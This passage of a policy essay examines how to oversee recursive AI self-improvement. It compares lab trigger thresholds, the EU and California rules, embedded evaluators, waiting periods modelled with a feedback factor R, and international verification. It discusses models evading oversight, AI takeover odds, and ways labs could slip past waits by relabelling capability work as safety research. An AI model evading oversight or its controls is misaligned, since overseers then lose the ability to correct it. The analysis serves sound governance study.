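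A loop with a constant R below 1 can sustain a fivefold pace only if R is at least 0.8, so weak feedback is much less likely to meet this test than to meet Anthropic's. But the test could give its warning late. If the pace were doubling every six months, it would rise from five to seven times the old rate during a three-month check.

OpenAI has since argued for stricter rules. Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks company frameworks may need to become mandatory standards. He favours combining stronger safeguards with coordinated slowdowns when developers need time to build confidence in those safeguards. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes a company statement saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement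 "unless and until it can be done safely".

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. The company reaches the first when its use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. The framework recommends tighter security at the second level, and it extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use of such models. Google's own governance bodies judge the evidence, and they have a lot of discretion because the framework gives no number for "substantially".

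| Trigger | What it tracks | How it could miss the critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI could replace all research staff | Automation | R may pass 1 while people still do part of the work |
| Anthropic: the pace doubles | Speed-up, observed or expected | The pace can double with R at only 0.5, or after R has passed 1 |
| OpenAI High: AI helps like a good engineer | Capability | A large uplift today doesn't show how much the next model will add |
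| OpenAI Critical: a superhuman research agent | Capability | Progress may get harder faster than the agent improves |
| OpenAI Critical: a fivefold pace for months | Observed speed-up | Acceleration may be far advanced by then |
| Google DeepMind: AI speeds up progress | Observed speed-up | The framework doesn't specify how large the speed-up must be |
| Google DeepMind: AI could replace any team | Automation | R may pass 1 earlier, or stay below 1 afterwards |

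Anyone who applies a speed-up trigger also has to decide what caused the speed-up. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, points out in *Iron Makes Iron* that AI systems that do research need chips to run on, and that every leading lab has greatly expanded its supply of chips. If a company doubles its pace by running many more copies of the same model, one auditor could attribute the gain to AI and another to the chips.

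### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always consider the risk of losing control of a model, and the code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to examine. But the signatories define their own risk levels. The Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research.

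California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their own models more directly. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks. New York's RAISE Act largely follows the California law but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

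These laws could reveal that a company considers its research agents dangerous, but they don't limit how much AI may contribute to research or how fast models may improve. Estimating R also requires figures that these laws don't produce. Sarma and her co-authors found no systematic reporting of how much of its research a company has automated, how much computing it gives to AI-directed experiments, or how much of its models' improvement comes from AI's ideas.

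Companies can also keep their legal duties separate from their own policies. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He worries that a company could satisfy a reporting law with a document that doesn't reflect how it makes decisions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

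Embedded evaluators could give outsiders a better view of what AI companies are doing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, they could visit the company's offices, use its systems and read its internal risk assessments. They could also publish their findings, with limited restrictions.

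Anthropic committed to this at once and OpenAI followed. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, recommended similar steps. Thezvi welcomes the pledges and thinks the companies are doing useful things. But he thinks they have fallen short of the pledges because they want to protect trade secrets and so haven't given evaluators all the access that employees have.

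METR's eleven-week study was a separate project. Chan and Huamani quote Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that it began well before the embedded evaluators arrived. The study still shows what evaluators can learn and what they may be unable to tell the public. Under its terms, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

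Evaluators with lasting access could collect most of the indicators needed to estimate R. If they worked inside several companies, those indicators would include transfer between laboratories.

OpenAI wants such measurements to be comparable between countries. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes the company's proposal for international technical standards, which would include shared measures of progress towards self-improvement, common procedures for reporting incidents, and rules on human oversight that trigger an immediate review. National governments would decide whether to put the standards into law. OpenAI doesn't intend them as a system for licensing or approving models, so an alarming measurement would lead to a review but wouldn't by itself stop the research.

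### Where should a rule draw the line?

A law on recursive self-improvement would need to define the term, and companies still disagree about what it means, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). A definition that included any use of AI to help improve models would cover every leading laboratory, but none would be covered yet if the improvement had to be fully autonomous.

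The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, has started a project to develop guidance for this problem. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish self-improvement from routine AI development, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A rule based on configurations could consider what an AI system is allowed to do as well as how capable it is. For example, an agent that proposes changes for people to approve might need fewer safeguards than the same agent with permission to start its own training runs. An inspector could check these permissions without estimating R. But requiring human approval doesn't guarantee that the loop is below the threshold, because R can stay high if people approve changes quickly. According to the institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, there is broad agreement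 that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on its form.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter, called "Pacing the Frontier", about the speed of automated AI research. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, explain that the letter asks the government to support international work on the tools needed to slow this research deliberately. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, identify three claims behind it:

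1. Companies are close to fully automating AI research.
2. Automated research would bring serious risks.
3. The ability to slow it down would be a good way to reduce those risks.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends preparing now for automated AI research and slowing down only if necessary. This is because there is empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, but less certainty about how much it would speed up AI or how severe the risks would be. Under the proposal, the government would specify when automated research is likely to become severely dangerous. Past that point, it would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

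Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks developers should probably slow down now. He argues that the security, governance and risk management needed to stop safely don't exist yet, and that people need time to build them before AI becomes much more capable. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

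Amodei opposes a full pause, but in November he proposed laws to slow the process. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five principles for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises:

- a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent safety tests, with government power to block unsafe models
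- evaluators embedded in companies
- a wait, possibly of 60 to 90 days, before a powerful new model may help develop its successors
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further

The last of these would work as a series of checkpoints. The developer of a model that reached a given level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before deploying it or building a more capable one. Such a checkpoint might apply when R is still low, which makes it a poor test of whether self-improvement is about to take off. Applying it then would still be reasonable if the model is dangerous in itself, for instance because it can carry out cyberattacks.

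Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future AI more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. The company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

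Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait far too short. He imagines that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI, in which case six such waits would add only 12 weeks. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and complains that Amodei proposes slowing to 85 when he ought to stop the car.

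### What would a waiting period do?

In Burtsev's model, delaying a training run or reducing the supply of chips slows research but leaves R unchanged, while a lasting limit on how much new models may contribute to research would weaken the feedback and could take a laboratory back below the threshold.

A waiting period lengthens the generation time without changing R, because the new model eventually gives the same help. It therefore belongs with the measures that slow research. Its effect depends on how fast the loop already is. The table below applies Burtsev's equation for a small lead to two laboratories that both start with an R of 2. One has a six-month loop, and the other has a one-month loop and does research ten times as fast.

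| Measure | Time for a lead to double, six-month loop | Time for a lead to double, one-month loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 months | 2.0 months |
| 14-day wait | 16.2 months | 2.5 months |
| 90-day wait | 18.9 months | 5.1 months |
| No wait, but R falls to 1.5 | 28 months | 3.6 months |

At the slower laboratory, a 14-day wait makes hardly any difference, and a 90-day wait has much less effect than lowering R to 1.5. At the faster laboratory, the 90-day wait has a larger effect than lowering R. The 14-day wait therefore has little effect today, but it would matter more if generations became very short. A fixed wait in every pass would also rule out a finite-time singularity.

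The calculation assumes that every improvement has to wait. Anthropic's rule covers only new models, so older ones can keep improving scaffolds, experiments and training code. If those quick changes could sustain the loop on their own, the wait would not hold it back. A company might also divide one large advance into several small ones, so that no single model clearly advanced the frontier.

A company could also end the wait at different times for different research teams, as in the staggered trial from the previous section. The result would help evaluators decide how long the next wait should be.

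### Lost benefits

Slowing AI research would also delay useful results, such as new medicines and materials. Ball mainly objects that governments might ban an ordinary and valuable practice because they confuse it with a dangerous one. He distinguishes "weak" recursion, in which a technology helps produce more and better versions of itself, from "strong" recursion, in which it plans and builds its successor alone. Examples of weak recursion include iron tools, which helped people make more iron, and railways, which carried materials for new railways. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion.

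Ball would allow weak recursion. He points out that AI companies use AI to monitor agents, strengthen their security and study how models work, so a ban could make AI less safe. But he supports embedded evaluators, audits of safety practices, and laws that keep people in control of AI development.

His distinction is based on how much of the work is automated, so it doesn't settle whether self-improvement could run away. If people still chose every project, the recursion would be weak, but each new model could raise their output enough to push R above 1 and make the acceleration self-sustaining. Ball accepts that weak recursion could make AI progress faster than ever before over the next year or so, and make the most advanced systems considerably more dangerous. He thinks those risks justify oversight but not a ban.

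A waiting period is much milder than a ban, and Anthropic's version still allows the new model to do safety research. But some of that research may also make models more capable, as Ball notes of alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside models). A company that wanted to avoid the wait could describe capability research as safety work, so evaluators would have to check what the model was doing rather than rely on the project's name.

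Others think Amodei's proposals don't go far enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Their ban depends on a level of capability, so it could not show whether a laboratory below that level had already crossed the critical threshold.

### Rivals who don't comply

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Amodei therefore wants governments to help companies coordinate, which may require exemptions from antitrust law. He also fears that authoritarian states could overtake democracies during a pause, so he wants to keep American limits on chip exports to China while seeking agreements on safety. Thezvi thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and that other ways to restrain China weaken this objection to a pause.

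One laboratory's restraint can sometimes help even if its rival carries on. In the earlier example, two laboratories that learn from each other each had an R of 0.7 alone but a joint R of 1.1. If one of them halved the further gains it made from every improvement, whether its own or its rival's, the joint R would fall to about 0.86, below the threshold of 1. This works only because neither laboratory could sustain the loop alone. If the rival had an R of 1.2 by itself, nothing the other laboratory did could bring the joint R below 1.

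An international agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. Inspectors might notice a huge new data centre, but would find it much harder to tell whether a laboratory had let its newest model work on the next model. Fist and colleagues recommend developing technology faster so that governments can verify an agreement even if they distrust each other. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, which would give it more time to manage the risks and more influence in negotiations.

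In September 2026, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could help contain an incident after it had begun, but it wouldn't limit the use of AI in research or help either country verify what the other is doing.

### Secrecy and false alarms

Information that would help outsiders judge a company's progress could also help its competitors go faster. McCandlish gave this reason for removing so much from METR's report. Confidential access for evaluators or a regulator would reduce this conflict, but the public would then have to rely on their judgement. Zinner's account of the November determination shows that even a cautious decision can be hard to evaluate when the forecasts behind it are secret.

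False alarms are harder to avoid. METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private August risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times by mid-July, just short of the policy's twofold threshold. Yet most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by then. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates, so the calculation could not reliably establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

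A rule based directly on R would have the same problem. With the 30% errors assumed earlier, if a regulator stopped research whenever an estimate of R reached 0.6, about five in six stops would come while the loop was still below the threshold. Waiting for an estimate above 1 would avoid many false alarms, but a laboratory could then spend months above the threshold before the regulator stopped it.

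A regulator can therefore strengthen its response as the estimate of R rises. At a low estimate, it could require more detailed records and an outside review, which cost little if the alarm turns out to be false. It could reserve longer waits or limits on the use of new models for a higher estimate. Fist and colleagues similarly require each of their recommendations to be cheap, or clearly useful, even if automated research never becomes dangerous.
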